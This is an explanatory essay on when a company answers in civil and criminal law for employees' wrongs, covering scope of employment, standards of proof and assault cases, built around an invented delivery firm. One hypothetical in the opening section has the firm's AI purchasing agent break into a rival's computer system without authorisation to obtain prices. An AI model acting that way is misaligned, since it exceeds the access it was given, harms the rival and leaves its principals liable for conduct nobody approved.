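# When a company answers for an employee's wrongful act: civil and criminal liability, and the case of AI agents

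## The two kinds of case that can follow one wrongful act

Corporate liability is the body of law that decides when a company must answer for what people do on its behalf. The law treats a company as a person, separate from its owners and staff, that can own property, make contracts, sue and be sued. But a company acts only through others, and when one of them hurts somebody in the course of the job, the injured person can sue the company for money and the state can prosecute it for a crime, in separate cases. In the United States and England, these lawsuits are routine, but prosecutions of the company are uncommon, even when the employee's act was plainly criminal.

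The same two questions now arise for firms that give work to AI agents, which are AI systems that take a series of actions toward a goal with little human direction at each step. The law does not treat these systems as employees or as persons of any kind.

Three incidents at an invented firm, Larkfield Parcels, illustrate the questions. A driver, an employee on his delivery round, runs a red light and hits a pedestrian, whose losses come to $400,000. A guard at the firm's depot, also an employee, quarrels with a customer over a parcel and breaks the customer's jaw. The AI agent that the firm uses to buy supplies enters a rival's computer system without permission in order to obtain prices, though nobody at Larkfield told it to do so.

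### The civil claim

A tort is a civil wrong for which the victim can claim damages, meaning money to make up for the loss. The victim starts the case, chooses whom to sue and may agree to settle at any time. What the victim must prove depends on the tort. The pedestrian would sue in negligence and would have to prove that the driver owed her a duty to take reasonable care, that he fell short of it, and that his failure caused her losses. The customer would sue in battery, which is intentional and unlawful physical contact with another person. He would have to prove that the guard meant to hit him, but not that the guard meant to break his jaw.

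Both victims could sue the employee alone, but few drivers or guards have $400,000. The company may be liable in two ways. Vicarious liability makes one person answer for another's wrong because of their relationship, even if the first person was not at fault. If it applies, the pedestrian must prove the driver's negligence and his connection with Larkfield, and Larkfield then pays, however carefully it chose and trained him. Direct liability is for the company's own fault. If Larkfield had kept the driver on the road after a string of red-light offences, the pedestrian could make that decision part of her case, but she would have to prove that the company itself had been careless.

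Little of this depends on whether the employer is a company. Open Casebook's *Enforcement of Regulations against Corporations*, a teaching text, notes that civil law imputes employees' acts to a corporation just as it would to an individual employer. The analysis does depend on the wrongdoer being a person, which makes it harder to apply to the AI purchasing agent.

### The prosecution

In a criminal case, with few exceptions, a public prosecutor acting for the state decides whether to bring charges, what to charge and whether to drop the case. In an example from the legal guide *What Is the Difference Between Civil and Criminal Court?*, a pedestrian injured by a driver would probably testify at the driver's trial but would not control the prosecution.

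Most serious crimes have two parts, a prohibited act and a guilty state of mind, or mens rea. Depending on the offence, the mens rea may be intent, knowledge, recklessness or criminal negligence. The guard's punch has both parts. The red light is less obvious because the driver meant no harm, but many legislatures have made careless driving an offence in itself. In England, a driver commits it by driving below the standard of a competent and careful driver, according to the Judicial College's *Crown Court Compendium Part I* (2024), which judges use to direct juries. This standard is very close to the test for negligence, so Larkfield's driver could easily lose both cases. Tigar's *It Does the Crime But Not the Time* (1990) points out that many American regulatory statutes, on matters such as safety and pollution, punish the act without requiring any mens rea.

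Larkfield, as a company, could not drive or lose its temper. Before a court can convict a company, it needs a rule for treating somebody's act, and usually somebody's state of mind, as the company's own. This is called attribution. It differs in principle from vicarious liability, under which the wrong remains the employee's and the company only pays for it, but in practice the distinction is blurred. The U.S. Sentencing Commission's *Sentencing of Organizations* (2025) uses the language of tort to describe federal criminal law, under which organisations are generally "vicariously liable for offenses committed by their agents". English law starts from a much narrower rule.

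### How certain the court must be

In a civil claim, the victim wins if her version is more likely true than not. American lawyers call this standard a preponderance of the evidence, and English lawyers call it the balance of probabilities. The Mississippi Bar's *The Difference Between a Civil and Criminal Case* describes it as a chance above 50 percent. In a criminal case, the prosecutor must prove guilt beyond a reasonable doubt. English judges prefer to tell jurors that they must be "sure", which the Judicial College treats as the same standard.

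Suppose the only dispute about the collision is the colour of the light. Two passers-by remember red, the driver remembers amber, and there was no camera. Jurors who think it 70 percent likely that the light was red should find for the pedestrian in her civil claim. They should acquit the driver if they hear the same evidence at his criminal trial. The verdicts are consistent, because the acquittal means only that the jury was not sure.

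Nobody has settled what number, if any, "sure" stands for. In one English case the jurors asked whether they needed to be 100 percent certain. The trial judge said no, and told them that a reasonable doubt is the sort that might affect their minds in important decisions of their own. The Court of Appeal approved the answer, though the Judicial College advises judges to elaborate as little as possible. In *Reasonable doubt?*, Zander (2026) notes that the English direction has stayed essentially the same for decades. After looking at two studies of how people understand it, he calls for an expert committee to consider whether jurors need more help. When the U.S. Supreme Court compared standards of proof in *Addington v. Texas* (1979), it admitted that there were no directly relevant empirical studies of how jurors understand them. It defended the difference on the ground that the parties to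 a dispute over money should share the risk of a wrong result about equally, whereas in a criminal trial society takes on nearly all of that risk.

In England, the civil standard of proof does not change even when the accusation is grave. 4BC's *Re B (Children)*, a barristers' note on a 2008 House of Lords decision, explains that a fact must be more probable than not, and that courts use common sense to allow for how unlikely the alleged event was to begin with. So the customer with the broken jaw can accuse the guard of what amounts to a crime and still need only prove it on the balance of probabilities. The UK Supreme Court's *R (on the application of Maughan) v Her Majesty’s Senior Coroner* (2020) applied the same standard to inquests, where a jury may now find unlawful killing on evidence that could not support a conviction. Some American states require an intermediate standard, "clear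 and convincing" evidence, in civil cases that allege fraud or similar wrongdoing, because a defendant's reputation is at stake as well as money.

Criminal cases have exceptions too. Under section 40 of Britain's Health and Safety at Work Act 1974, for example, once the prosecution has shown a danger that the employer had to guard against, the employer must prove that it was not reasonably practicable to do more, though only on the balance of probabilities.

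### What each court can order

A civil court mainly orders damages. Larkfield would owe the pedestrian her $400,000, and American courts can add punitive damages for outrageous conduct. The court can also order a party to do or stop doing something, so the rival might ask it to make Larkfield delete the copied prices and stay out of the system. It cannot imprison anyone as punishment for the tort.

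A criminal court can imprison the driver or the guard, but it can punish a company only with fines, restitution (compensation paid to the victim as part of the sentence) and probation (a period under court-imposed conditions). Of the 110 organisations in the U.S. Sentencing Commission's *Organizations Section* for fiscal year 2025, 101 had pleaded guilty, and the courts put 84 on probation.

GovInfo's *Title 18—Crimes and Criminal Procedure*, the text of the federal criminal code, caps an organisation's fine for a felony at the highest of three figures: $500,000, the amount set in the statute that creates the offence, or twice the gain or loss that the offence caused. A federal felony that cost its victim $400,000 would normally carry a fine of up to $800,000, or more if the statute allowed it. The fine goes to the government, but if the company cannot afford both the fine and restitution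 to a private victim, the court must reduce the fine. The red-light case would fall under state law, which has its own and usually far smaller penalties.

A company may face similar sums in damages and fines, and a large damages award may well hurt it more than a fine, but a conviction adds blame. Tigar borrows the legal scholar Henry Hart's definition of criminal conduct as conduct that incurs the community's "formal and solemn pronouncement" of moral condemnation. A conviction can also help the victim when she sues, since American courts may stop a convicted company from disputing the same facts again.

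### How companies became open to prosecution

For a long time English judges doubted that a company could commit a crime. Their usual authority was a statement by Chief Justice Holt in 1701: "A corporation is not indictable but the particular members of it are." (To indict is to charge formally with a serious crime.) *Corporate Criminal Accountability* (Brickey, 1982) prints the whole report of the case, which contains only that sentence and gives no facts or reasons. Judges still cited it with approval, and William Blackstone's *Commentaries*, the standard eighteenth-century account of English law, took the same view. On this view, a company had no mind to form an intent and no body to imprison. Baron Thurlow, a Lord Chancellor of the same century, reportedly complained that it had "no soul to be damned, and no body to be kicked".

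The rule was never as complete as Holt's sentence suggests. From at least 1635, English courts held the inhabitants of towns and counties criminally liable for letting roads and bridges decay, mostly to get the repairs done. American courts took up the practice. In 1834 a New York court considered an indictment of the city of Albany over a river basin choked with mud and dead animals. It explained that the public's remedy was a prosecution, while anyone who had suffered a particular injury could sue. Twenty years later a Massachusetts court, in a case about a company that had neglected its road, called prosecutions and private suits "distinct remedies for distinct injuries".

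These were all failures to act. Judges extended companies' criminal liability to positive acts in the 1840s and 1850s, when railways were cutting across public highways, by borrowing from tort. In 1846 an English court upheld the indictment of a railway company that had cut through a road and left debris on it. Lord Denman found it a "startling incongruity" that a company should answer for what it failed to do and not for what it did. In New Jersey in 1852, a railroad argued that a company cannot use force. The court replied that companies were already paying damages for their agents' trespasses and assaults, and that a company without hands "may employ the hands of others". A Massachusetts court added in 1854 that the distinction between acts and failures to act was often meaningless, since a bridge that blocks a river is both a failure to build a proper bridge and the building of an improper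 one.

All three courts declined to extend companies' criminal liability to crimes that require an evil intent. They thought only human beings could commit perjury or violence against the person. But by the later nineteenth century, as Brickey shows, civil courts were making American companies pay for their employees' batteries, libels and malicious prosecutions. This made the criminal rule look odd, and in 1909 the U.S. Supreme Court, in *New York Central v. United States*, upheld a railroad's conviction based on its agents' knowledge and purposes.

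### Where the two answers can separate

Companies can thus face both civil and criminal cases, and the criminal rules grew out of the civil ones. But the outcomes can differ, because a prosecution of the company can fail at any of four points. If it does, the victim can still sue.

1. **Whether the act is a crime at all.** Many torts are not. A Larkfield clerk who forgets to mop up a spill may cost the firm a good deal in damages without having committed any offence. The purchasing agent raises the problem in a new form: a person who knowingly broke into the rival's system would commit a crime in either country, but the agent is not a person, and no human at Larkfield knew.

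2. **Whether the law attributes the act to the company.** The customer's civil claim turns on how closely the guard's punch was connected with his job. A criminal court has to decide whether the punch, and the intent behind it, were Larkfield's own, and it may use a different test.

3. **Whether a prosecutor charges the company.** The pedestrian needs nobody's permission to sue. A prosecutor with a good case against Larkfield may still charge only the driver, or settle for something short of a conviction, or spend the time on another matter.

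4. **Whether the evidence meets the criminal standard.** The 70 percent case about the traffic light is enough to win the pedestrian her $400,000 and too weak to convict anyone. The gap widens when the prosecutor must also prove what somebody inside a large firm knew or intended.

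## When an employer must pay for an employee's carelessness

The pedestrian's claim against Larkfield Parcels depends on a rule that American lawyers call respondeat superior, Latin for "let the master answer". Under this rule, an employer is vicariously liable for torts its employees commit within the scope of their employment. The pedestrian must therefore show that the driver committed a tort, that he was an employee or something close to one, and that the tort fell within the scope of his employment. English law has the same requirements.

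### Did the worker commit a tort?

If the light was green and the pedestrian stepped out without warning, the driver was not negligent, and Larkfield is not vicariously liable however badly she was hurt. If he was negligent, Larkfield's vicarious liability does not depend on whether the company was negligent too. Under the New Jersey Courts' *Charge 5.10H*, a model jury instruction, jurors who find the employee negligent must find the employer negligent "to the same extent", provided that the employer admits the employee was acting within the scope of his job. The wording is a little misleading, since the employer may not have been careless, but it correctly makes the employer liable for the same amount as the employee.

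### Was the worker an employee?

A householder who hires an electrician is not usually liable if the electrician carelessly starts a fire next door. The electrician is an independent contractor, someone who agrees to produce a result but runs his own business. English judges have applied this rule since at least 1840, and American courts generally follow it.

The American Law Institute's *Restatement of the Law, Third, Agency* (2006), a summary of case law that courts often follow, gives the usual American test in section 7.07. Someone who acts on another's behalf is an employee if the other person controls how he does the work, or has the right to. The right to control is enough, so it does not matter that nobody from Larkfield was in the van. An unpaid helper can also be an employee for this purpose.

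Control comes in degrees, and courts look at the surrounding facts to judge it. Open Casebook's *Vicarious Liability* reprints a list from the 1958 version of the Restatement, and the commentary to section 7.07 carries over much of it. LSU Law's *Who Is an Independent Contractor?* sets out similar factors:

- how far the agreement lets the hirer control the details of the work
- whether the worker has a distinct occupation or business
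- whether people in the area usually do such work under direction or as unsupervised specialists
- how much skill the work takes
- who supplies the tools and the place of work

Some states use shorter lists. According to the Fourth Circuit's *Blankenship v. Necco LLC* (2019), West Virginia courts consider who selected the worker, who paid him, who could dismiss him and who had the power of control.

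A firm cannot settle whether a worker is its employee by calling him an independent contractor. In *Pfadt v. Wheels Assured Delivery Systems, Inc* (2022), decided by the Court of Appeals of Indiana, a man delivering packages crossed the centre line and hit another car head-on. Both drivers died, and his passenger was badly hurt. Under his "Independent Contractor Agreement", he supplied the vehicle, chose his routes and could work for others. But the agreement also bound drivers to the company's policies and procedures, and let the company require uniforms and put its name on the vehicle. The company's records showed that he drove for it several days a week, for weeks on end, with sheets that listed each stop. The trial judge ruled for the company without a trial, adopting its draft order word for word. The appeal court reversed the ruling and sent the case back.

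In English law, a business can also be liable for the wrongs of people who are not its employees but whose relationship with it is "akin to employment". The leading case is the UK Supreme Court's *Barclays Bank plc v Various Claimants* (2020). Some 126 people alleged that a doctor had sexually assaulted them during medical examinations that the bank required for job applicants. The alleged wrongs were deliberate, but the same test for the relationship applies to careless ones. Lady Hale, for a unanimous court, asked whether the doctor was carrying on business on his own account or was in a relationship akin to employment with the bank. The bank had arranged the appointments and supplied the forms. But it paid him a fee for each report and no retainer, he could refuse any examination, and the work was a minor part of a practice with many clients. The court held that he was in business for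 himself, much like the bank's window cleaners or auditors, so the bank was not liable.

The court contrasted an earlier case, *Cox v Ministry of Justice* (2016), in which a prisoner carelessly injured the prison catering manager he worked under. The prison service was liable even though he had no contract of employment, because he was doing its work as part of its operations and had no business of his own. In doubtful cases, English judges may also ask whether the defendant created the risk by assigning the task, and whether it had at least some control over the worker.

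This matters most for drivers who find work through an app. Reyes (2023) points out that most American employment statutes sort paid workers into employees and independent contractors, with no class in between. British employment law has an intermediate class, "workers", who have some of an employee's rights. Lady Hale was tempted to use that class to decide vicarious liability as well, but declined because Parliament had created it for different reasons. An English court could therefore hold a delivery firm liable for a driver who is not its employee for other purposes.

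If Larkfield borrowed a driver from an agency, an English court might hold both firms liable for the driver's carelessness, as the Court of Appeal did in 2005 when a fitter's mate on loan to another contractor carelessly flooded a factory. Larkfield could also be liable for an independent contractor's carelessness if it owed a duty that stayed with it whoever did the work. In 2013 the UK Supreme Court held that a school owed such a duty to pupils for whom it had arranged compulsory swimming lessons with an independent contractor.

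### Was the act within the scope of the job?

An act can be within the scope of employment even if the employer did not want it done, such as when a driver runs a red light while making a delivery. Under section 7.07, an employee acts within the scope of employment when he does assigned work or anything else that is subject to the employer's control. He acts outside it when he pursues an independent course of conduct that he does not intend to serve any purpose of the employer. A careless act during the work is normally within the scope, even if the employee did it for his own comfort. In 1942 the House of Lords, then the highest British court, held an employer liable for a fire that started when its driver, while working at a filling station, lit a cigarette and threw the match on the floor.

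The hard cases involve side trips. In *Joel v Morison* (1834), a servant with his master's horse and cart had gone out of his way to visit a friend when he knocked down a man crossing a London street. According to Case Judgments' *Joel v Morison (1834)*, the victim broke a leg and had to pay others to run his business for six months. The judge, Baron Parke, said that a master is liable if the servant makes a detour while on the master's business, but not if he is "going on a frolic of his own". The master had to pay. In *Storey v Ashton* (1869), a driver had finished his deliveries and, instead of returning, set off in a different direction to visit a colleague's relative. The court treated this as a new and independent journey, so the employer was not liable to the pedestrian the driver injured.

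The Eighth Circuit's *Magee v. United States of America* (2021) is a modern example of a frolic. A Missouri mail carrier left his route at 12:50 p.m., drove half a mile to a shop and bought dog food for a friend. He stopped for a drink, then took the food to the friend's house and had a break there. At about 1:15 he got back into the postal van, put it into drive instead of reverse, and knocked the friend through the wall of the house. The federal government is liable for its employees' negligence only when they act within the scope of their employment, and the court held that this errand was outside it. The carrier had left a fixed route for about 25 minutes, without permission, for a purpose unrelated to the mail. The court rejected the argument that he was on his way back to work, because an employee who has made a substantial deviation generally returns to the job only when he reaches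 the point where he left it or another place where the job requires him to be.

A shorter stop may come out the other way. The store manager in the Tenth Circuit's *O'Shea v. Welch* (2003) was driving his own car to his company's district office in Kansas with football tickets for other managers. On the spur of the moment he turned left towards a service station, to get an estimate for routine maintenance, and hit another car. The trial judge thought that no reasonable jury could place the turn within his job. The appeal court disagreed and sent the question to a jury. The manager was only feet from his direct route and minutes into the stop, he often used the car for work, and his position probably gave him some freedom to attend to personal needs. The court listed six factors:

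1. the employee's intent
2. the nature, time and place of the deviation
3. how long it took
4. the work for which the employer hired him
5. the incidental acts that the employer could reasonably expect
6. how much freedom he had in doing the job

The court found that about half the states had applied some version of this approach, and it found none that had considered and rejected it.

These factors do not produce a sharp line. A five-minute stop for coffee is almost certainly a detour and a two-hour trip across town is almost certainly a frolic, but many ordinary errands fall somewhere in between, with precedents on both sides. The rule for the journey home is clearer. In the Eighth Circuit's *Blais v. United States of America* (2022), a rural mail carrier who had finished his round and returned the undeliverable mail was outside the scope of his employment when he had a fatal collision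 with another motorist on his drive home.

### Training, prohibitions and the direct claim

Vicarious liability does not depend on fault, so Larkfield cannot defend itself by showing that it checked the driver's licence, trained him well and told him in his handbook never to run a red light. If forbidding carelessness were a defence, every employer would forbid it and none would be vicariously liable for it. Under the Kansas jury instruction in *O'Shea*, the test is whether the employer should fairly have foreseen the conduct from the nature of the job, and not necessarily whether it authorised or forbade the conduct. In *Oil Daily, Inc. v. Faulkner* (1960), the Tenth Circuit, applying Oklahoma law, repeated that a driver does not abandon his work merely by disobeying an instruction about which road to take.

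Yet the mail carrier's employer escaped liability partly because of its rules. The two results are consistent because the rules were of different kinds. An employee who disobeys an order about how to do the work, such as "stop at red lights", is still doing that work. A rule about what the work includes, such as "no personal trips in the van", can be evidence of where the job ends, especially if the employer enforces it. Such a rule isn't conclusive, and a brief stop may fall within the job even if the handbook forbids it.

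Careful training and checking do matter when the victim makes a direct claim for negligent hiring, supervision or retention. The pedestrian would have to prove that Larkfield knew, or should have known, that the driver was unfit, that it failed to do what a reasonable employer would have done, and that this failure contributed to her injury. Repeated red-light offences on his record would help her prove all three, but repeated late timesheets would not, because they are unrelated to how he drives.

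If vicarious liability is certain, the direct claim adds little to her compensation, since she can recover her $400,000 only once. It is useful when vicarious liability is in doubt, because a firm can itself be careless in choosing a contractor or in giving a van to someone it knows will misuse it. The injured passenger in *Pfadt* made both claims, alleging that the delivery company was liable for the driver's negligence and had itself been negligent in hiring and keeping him.

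### Who pays in the end

When Larkfield is vicariously liable, the driver remains liable too. Their liability is joint and several, so the pedestrian may collect the full $400,000 from either of them, or part from each, but no more than $400,000 in total. Many American states have limited joint and several liability between separate wrongdoers, so that each pays only its own share. This makes little difference here, because the employer is liable for the employee's whole share.

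She will almost certainly collect from Larkfield. In principle, Larkfield can then recover the money from the driver, a right called indemnity. The classic English case is *Lister v Romford Ice*, which the House of Lords decided in 1957. A lorry driver reversed into his father, who was his assistant and worked for the same company. The father won £1,600 from the company, and its insurers paid. They then sued the son in the company's name without asking its consent, using an insurer's right to take over a policyholder's claims after paying out (subrogation). The Law Lords held that an employee owes his employer a contractual duty to take care, and that the son had broken it. By three to two, they refused to read into his contract a promise that the employer's insurance would protect him.

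Taken at face value, the decision would let a firm pass the cost of every accident to its staff. The government appointed a committee to consider this, and its report, *Lister v. The Romford Ice and Cold Storage Company Limited* (Ministry of Labour and National Service, 1959), found that employers hardly ever used the right. Most thought it wrong to make an employee pay for the sort of slip that is bound to happen from time to time. If the conduct was worse, they had usually dismissed the employee and saw no point in suing. Employers and insurers also feared that suing would harm industrial relations. Employees could pay little in any case. One court ordered a crane driver to repay £110 at £1 a month, which would have taken him more than nine years.

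Even some of the reported cases were not really attempts to take an employee's money. In one, over damages of more than £9,000, the employer sued its driver to reach his insurers. In 1953 a group of British insurers made a "gentleman's agreement" not to pursue an employee over an injury to a fellow employee unless the employer consented, with exceptions for collusion and wilful misconduct. The agreement would not have covered a claim by a member of the public, such as the pedestrian. According to LawTeacher's *Lister v Romford Ice* (2018, updated March 2026), *Lister* remains good law, but insurers' restraint has greatly reduced its practical effect. American employers have a similar right and also seldom use it.

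The cost therefore usually falls on a liability insurer. A second ruling in the football-ticket case, the Tenth Circuit's *O'Shea v. Welch* (2004), shows how such a policy can divide the risk. The employer's motor policy covered the employer's own vicarious liability and anyone who drove a company vehicle with permission. It covered employees in their own cars only while they were on the employer's business, which the court read to mean within the scope of employment. That limit mattered a great deal to the injured man because he was trying to collect from the insurer. He had a judgment for $1,014,503.70 against the manager personally but had agreed not to collect it from the manager's own assets.

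### The red-light case, with one fact changed at a time

Larkfield's driver had a duty to take care, ran a red light and caused losses of $400,000. He was an employee driving the firm's van on a round that the firm had set when the collision happened. All three steps are satisfied, so Larkfield owes $400,000. If it has a $1 million policy with a $10,000 deductible (the part of a claim that the policyholder bears), the insurer pays $390,000 and Larkfield pays $10,000, plus any increase in its premiums, while the driver probably pays nothing.

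The table shows the result when a single fact changes. Where both columns show a sum, it is the same debt, and the pedestrian can collect it only once.

| Facts | Driver owes | Larkfield owes vicariously |
|---|---|---|
| Employee on his round | $400,000 | $400,000 |
| Independent contractor | $400,000 | $0 |
| Employee on a substantial private errand | $400,000 | $0 |
| Employee on his round, pedestrian 25% at fault | $300,000 | $300,000 |

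**The driver is a contractor.** Suppose he owns his van, works for several firms and accepts or refuses jobs as he likes. The pedestrian's loss is still $400,000, but how much she receives now depends on what he can pay. If he has $100,000 of insurance and no savings, she collects $100,000 and bears the other $300,000, unless she can prove that Larkfield was careless in choosing him. If he turns out to drive only for Larkfield, in its uniform and on its fixed routes, a court may well decide that he was an employee, and Larkfield would owe the full $400,000.

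**The driver is on a private errand.** Suppose halfway through his round he drives across town to help his sister move a sofa, and runs the light on the way. This looks like a frolic, so Larkfield is not vicariously liable. But its insurer may still have to pay on the driver's behalf if the policy covers anyone using the van with permission and he had permission for this trip. Some states, including New York, also make a vehicle's owner liable for the negligence of people who drive it with the owner's permission. If the driver had only turned off his route to buy a sandwich, Larkfield would probably still owe $400,000.

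**The pedestrian is partly at fault.** Suppose she was looking at her phone as she crossed, and the jury puts 25 percent of the blame on her. The table is based on pure comparative fault, a rule that reduces damages by the victim's share of the blame, however large that share is. She therefore recovers $300,000 of the $400,000. The reduction also applies to Larkfield, because its liability follows the driver's.

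The choice of rule can matter more than the victim's percentage of fault. Many states use modified comparative fault, which gives the same $300,000 here but bars the claim once the victim's share reaches about half. If the jury had put 60 percent of the blame on her, she would recover $160,000 under the pure rule and nothing under the modified one. A few states, such as Maryland and Virginia, keep the older contributory negligence rule, under which even her 25 percent would normally defeat the claim. English courts reduce the award to reflect the victim's share. In a 1952 case that the Ministry of Labour's committee recorded, an operator started a machine while a colleague's hand was in it. The court held the two men equally responsible and ordered their employer to pay half the full damages, but allowed the employer to recover that half from the operator.

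## When an employer must pay for an employee's assault

Like the pedestrian, the customer with the broken jaw must prove that there was a tort, that an employee committed it, and that it was within the scope of employment. The first two are easy to prove. The guard hit him deliberately, which is battery, and Larkfield Parcels employs the guard. A guard may use reasonable force to protect property, but breaking a jaw over a parcel is almost certainly more than that. The argument will be about scope, because Larkfield did not hire the guard to hit customers.

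### Why deliberate violence strains the scope test

For most of the twentieth century, English judges relied on a formula from John Salmond's 1907 textbook on torts, which made an employer liable for wrongful acts it had authorised and for wrongful ways of doing authorised acts. The UK Supreme Court's *Trustees of the Barry Congregation of Jehovah's Witnesses v BXB* (2023) explains why this formula failed. It fits a driver who runs a red light, because he is doing his job badly. But a boarding-house warden who sexually abuses the boys in his care is doing the opposite of his job, and it is artificial to call the abuse an improper way of looking after them. Claims over child abuse were the main reason English judges began to revise the rule in 2001.

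If judges had ruled that deliberate violence is never part of a job, a nightclub would have to pay when a doorman carelessly shut a door on a customer's hand but not when he threw the customer down the stairs. That would be odd, because nightclubs hire doormen partly to use force. It would be just as bad to make employers pay for every assault that would not have happened but for the job. Most assaults at work meet that test, since the job brought the two people together, and Larkfield would be insuring the public against its employees' private quarrels.

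Courts have used three tests to decide cases between these extremes. One is based on the employee's purpose, another on the risks of the employer's business, and the third on the connection between the assault and the tasks the employer assigned.

### Did the employee mean to serve the employer?

The Restatement makes an exception for conduct that the employee does not intend to serve any purpose of the employer. This exception often determines whether an employer is liable for an employee's assault. It seldom matters in cases about carelessness, because a delivery driver who runs a red light is still trying to deliver parcels.

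The word "any" helps the victim because mixed motives are enough. A guard who punches a customer partly out of anger and partly to get him off the premises is still trying to serve a purpose of the employer, even if the punch was a stupid way to do it. The argument for the test is that an employer directs its staff by giving them ends to pursue, so it is fair to hold it liable for what they do in pursuing those ends. By the same reasoning, it is no more responsible for an employee who acts wholly for himself than for any other member of the public.

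Massachusetts courts apply this idea to assaults by considering whether the victim was interfering with the employee's work at the time. In *Miller v. Federated Department Stores* (1973), a customer told a store porter that people could get out of his way if he would say "excuse me", and the porter hit him. The state's highest court held that the store was not liable, because the porter was reacting to an annoying remark and the customer had not stopped him from doing anything. In *Manning v. Grimsley* (1981), spectators in Boston heckled a Baltimore Orioles pitcher who was warming up. He threw the ball towards them, and it went through a wire fence and hit one of them. A federal appeals court held that a jury could find the club liable, because persistent heckling, unlike the single remark in *Miller*, may interfere with the employee's work.

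The weakness of the purpose test is that it depends on what was in an angry person's mind, which a jury has to guess. Judges who want to compensate the victim can stretch it. In 1936 the American judge Learned Hand concluded that a drunken boatswain who knocked a sailor out of his bunk and ordered him to work might have thought that he was serving the ship. The test is also almost useless to victims of sexual assault, however much power the employer gave the attacker, because hardly anyone commits such an assault for an employer's sake. (A requirement that the employee intended to benefit the company appears in American federal criminal law too.)

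### Did the business create the risk?

*Ira S. Bushey & Sons v. United States* (1968) was about property damage, but its reasoning has greatly influenced assault cases. A Coast Guard ship was under repair in a floating drydock in Brooklyn. A seaman came back drunk from a night ashore and, for no reason anyone could discover, turned some wheels on the drydock wall that controlled the valves letting in water. The ship slid off its blocks and fell against the wall, and part of the drydock sank.

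Judge Henry Friendly, writing for a federal appeals court, held the government liable even though nobody could explain how the seaman might have thought he was serving the Coast Guard, and he did not pretend that the seaman had such a purpose. In Friendly's view, a business cannot justly disclaim responsibility for accidents that are "characteristic of its activities". Crews go ashore, get drunk, and have to cross the drydock to get back on board. Liability required only that damage of this general sort was to be expected over the long run, even if the employer took every reasonable precaution. It did not require the kind of harm that a careful employer would have foreseen and prevented, which is the test for negligence.

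Friendly based this on fairness and doubted the trial judge's economic argument. He pointed out that if the drydock's owner had to bear the loss, its insurers might press it to put locks on the valves, whereas making shipowners pay was less likely to prevent accidents.

He also said the government would not have been liable if the seaman had set fire to the bar where he was drinking, because sailors in bars create no risk that other customers do not. Nor would it have been liable if the seaman had recognised the drydock's security guard as his wife's lover and shot him, because the shooting would have come from his domestic life, not his work at sea.

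California courts also do not require that the employee meant to serve the employer, but they do require the assault to be an outgrowth of the work. In *Carr v. Wm. C. Crowell Co.* (1946), a builder's employee threw a hammer at another firm's worker in a dispute about how the work was going, and the builder had to pay. In *Lisa M. v. Henry Mayo Newhall Memorial Hospital* (1995), by contrast, the California Supreme Court held that a hospital was not vicariously liable for an ultrasound technician who molested a patient. The patient, a pregnant 19-year-old, had come in after a fall. After finishing his examination, the technician told her that he could find out the baby's sex by scanning further, and he molested her under that pretence. The job had given him privacy and a reason to touch her, but the court thought that his decision to exploit her did not arise from his work the way a fight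 between workmen arises from theirs.

The Supreme Court of Canada gave more weight to the power that a job confers. In *Bazley v Curry* (1999), a charity ran homes for emotionally troubled children, where the staff acted as substitute parents and even bathed the children and put them to bed. One employee was a paedophile. The charity had checked his background before hiring him and had received a good report. The court held it vicariously liable because its way of working had materially increased the risk of abuse. Judges were to consider:

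- how much opportunity the business gave the employee to abuse his power
- how far the wrong may have furthered the employer's aims
- whether the wrong was related to friction, confrontation or intimacy inherent in the business
- how much power the employee had over the victim
- how vulnerable the potential victims were

The same court decided *Jacobi v Griffiths* on the same day. The programme director of a children's recreation club had abused a brother and sister, almost always at his own home and outside working hours. The judges held, by four to three, that the club was not liable, because it offered group activities in public and the director had to create the intimacy he exploited himself. The close vote shows how much judges can disagree when they apply the list of factors. A Canadian court might well have reached a different result in *Lisa M.*, since the hospital's work was intimate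 and the technician had power over the patient.

### How close was the connection with the job?

English judges borrowed from *Bazley* when they developed the close connection test. In *Lister v Hesley Hall* (2001), the House of Lords held the employers of a school boarding house warden vicariously liable for his systematic abuse of boys aged 12 to 15. As the UK Supreme Court recounts, Lord Steyn found the abuse "inextricably interwoven" with the warden's duties. Lord Millett stressed that the warden had done more than take advantage of an opportunity, because the school had entrusted him with its responsibility to care for the boys and he had abused it. On this reasoning, a school would not normally be liable for the same assault by a gardener.

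The usual wording of the test comes from a case decided a year later, about a dishonest partner in a law firm. Judges ask whether the wrong was so closely connected with what the employee was authorised to do that the court can fairly regard it as done in the course of employment. Lord Nicholls, who formulated the test, admitted that it was imprecise. He thought this was inevitable because circumstances vary so much, and he advised judges to rely heavily on earlier decisions.

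In *Mohamud v Morrison* (2016), the UK Supreme Court applied the test broadly and held a supermarket liable for an attendant's attack on a customer. The man had asked at the kiosk of the supermarket's petrol station whether he could print some documents from a USB stick. The attendant refused, racially abused him and ordered him to leave, then followed him to his car, told him never to come back and beat him badly. According to the extract in Legal Action Group's *Mohamud v WM Morrison Supermarkets PLC*, Lord Toulson first considered what "field of activities" the employer had entrusted to the attendant. He then considered whether that position was connected closely enough with the attack to make liability right as a matter of "social justice", a principle he traced to Chief Justice Holt. Answering customers was the attendant's job, though he did it appallingly. The attack followed directly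 from the conversation at the kiosk, and the attendant was purporting to act for the supermarket when he ordered the man to stay away.

Some later judges read this as saying that an unbroken sequence of events between the job and the wrong was enough to make the employer liable, whatever the employee's motive. The same supermarket chain was sued again in *Morrison v Various Claimants* (2020). An internal auditor resented a disciplinary warning. When the company gave him its payroll data to pass to its outside auditors, he kept a copy and put the details of nearly 100,000 employees online. By the UK Supreme Court's account, the trial judge held the company liable because the events formed "an unbroken chain". The Supreme Court reversed the decision because the man's task was only to send the data to the auditors, and he published it to hurt his employer. It explained that motive had been irrelevant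 in *Mohamud* only because Lord Toulson had already concluded that the attendant was going about the supermarket's business.

The distinction is weaker than the court suggested. The petrol station attendant can hardly have been thinking much about the supermarket's interests when he beat a customer in the car park. But he was dealing with a customer, whereas the auditor was pursuing a grudge against the company itself.

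The *BXB* case of 2023 narrowed the test further. An elder of a Jehovah's Witnesses congregation raped a close friend after the two of them and their spouses had spent the morning evangelising, gone to a pub for lunch and returned to his house. He had been drinking and had quarrelled with his wife, who asked the friend to go and talk to him. His father, also an elder, had earlier asked the friend and her husband to give him extra support. The trial judge accepted that the friendship would have ended before the rape if the son had not been an elder. The judge awarded her £62,000, and the Court of Appeal agreed.

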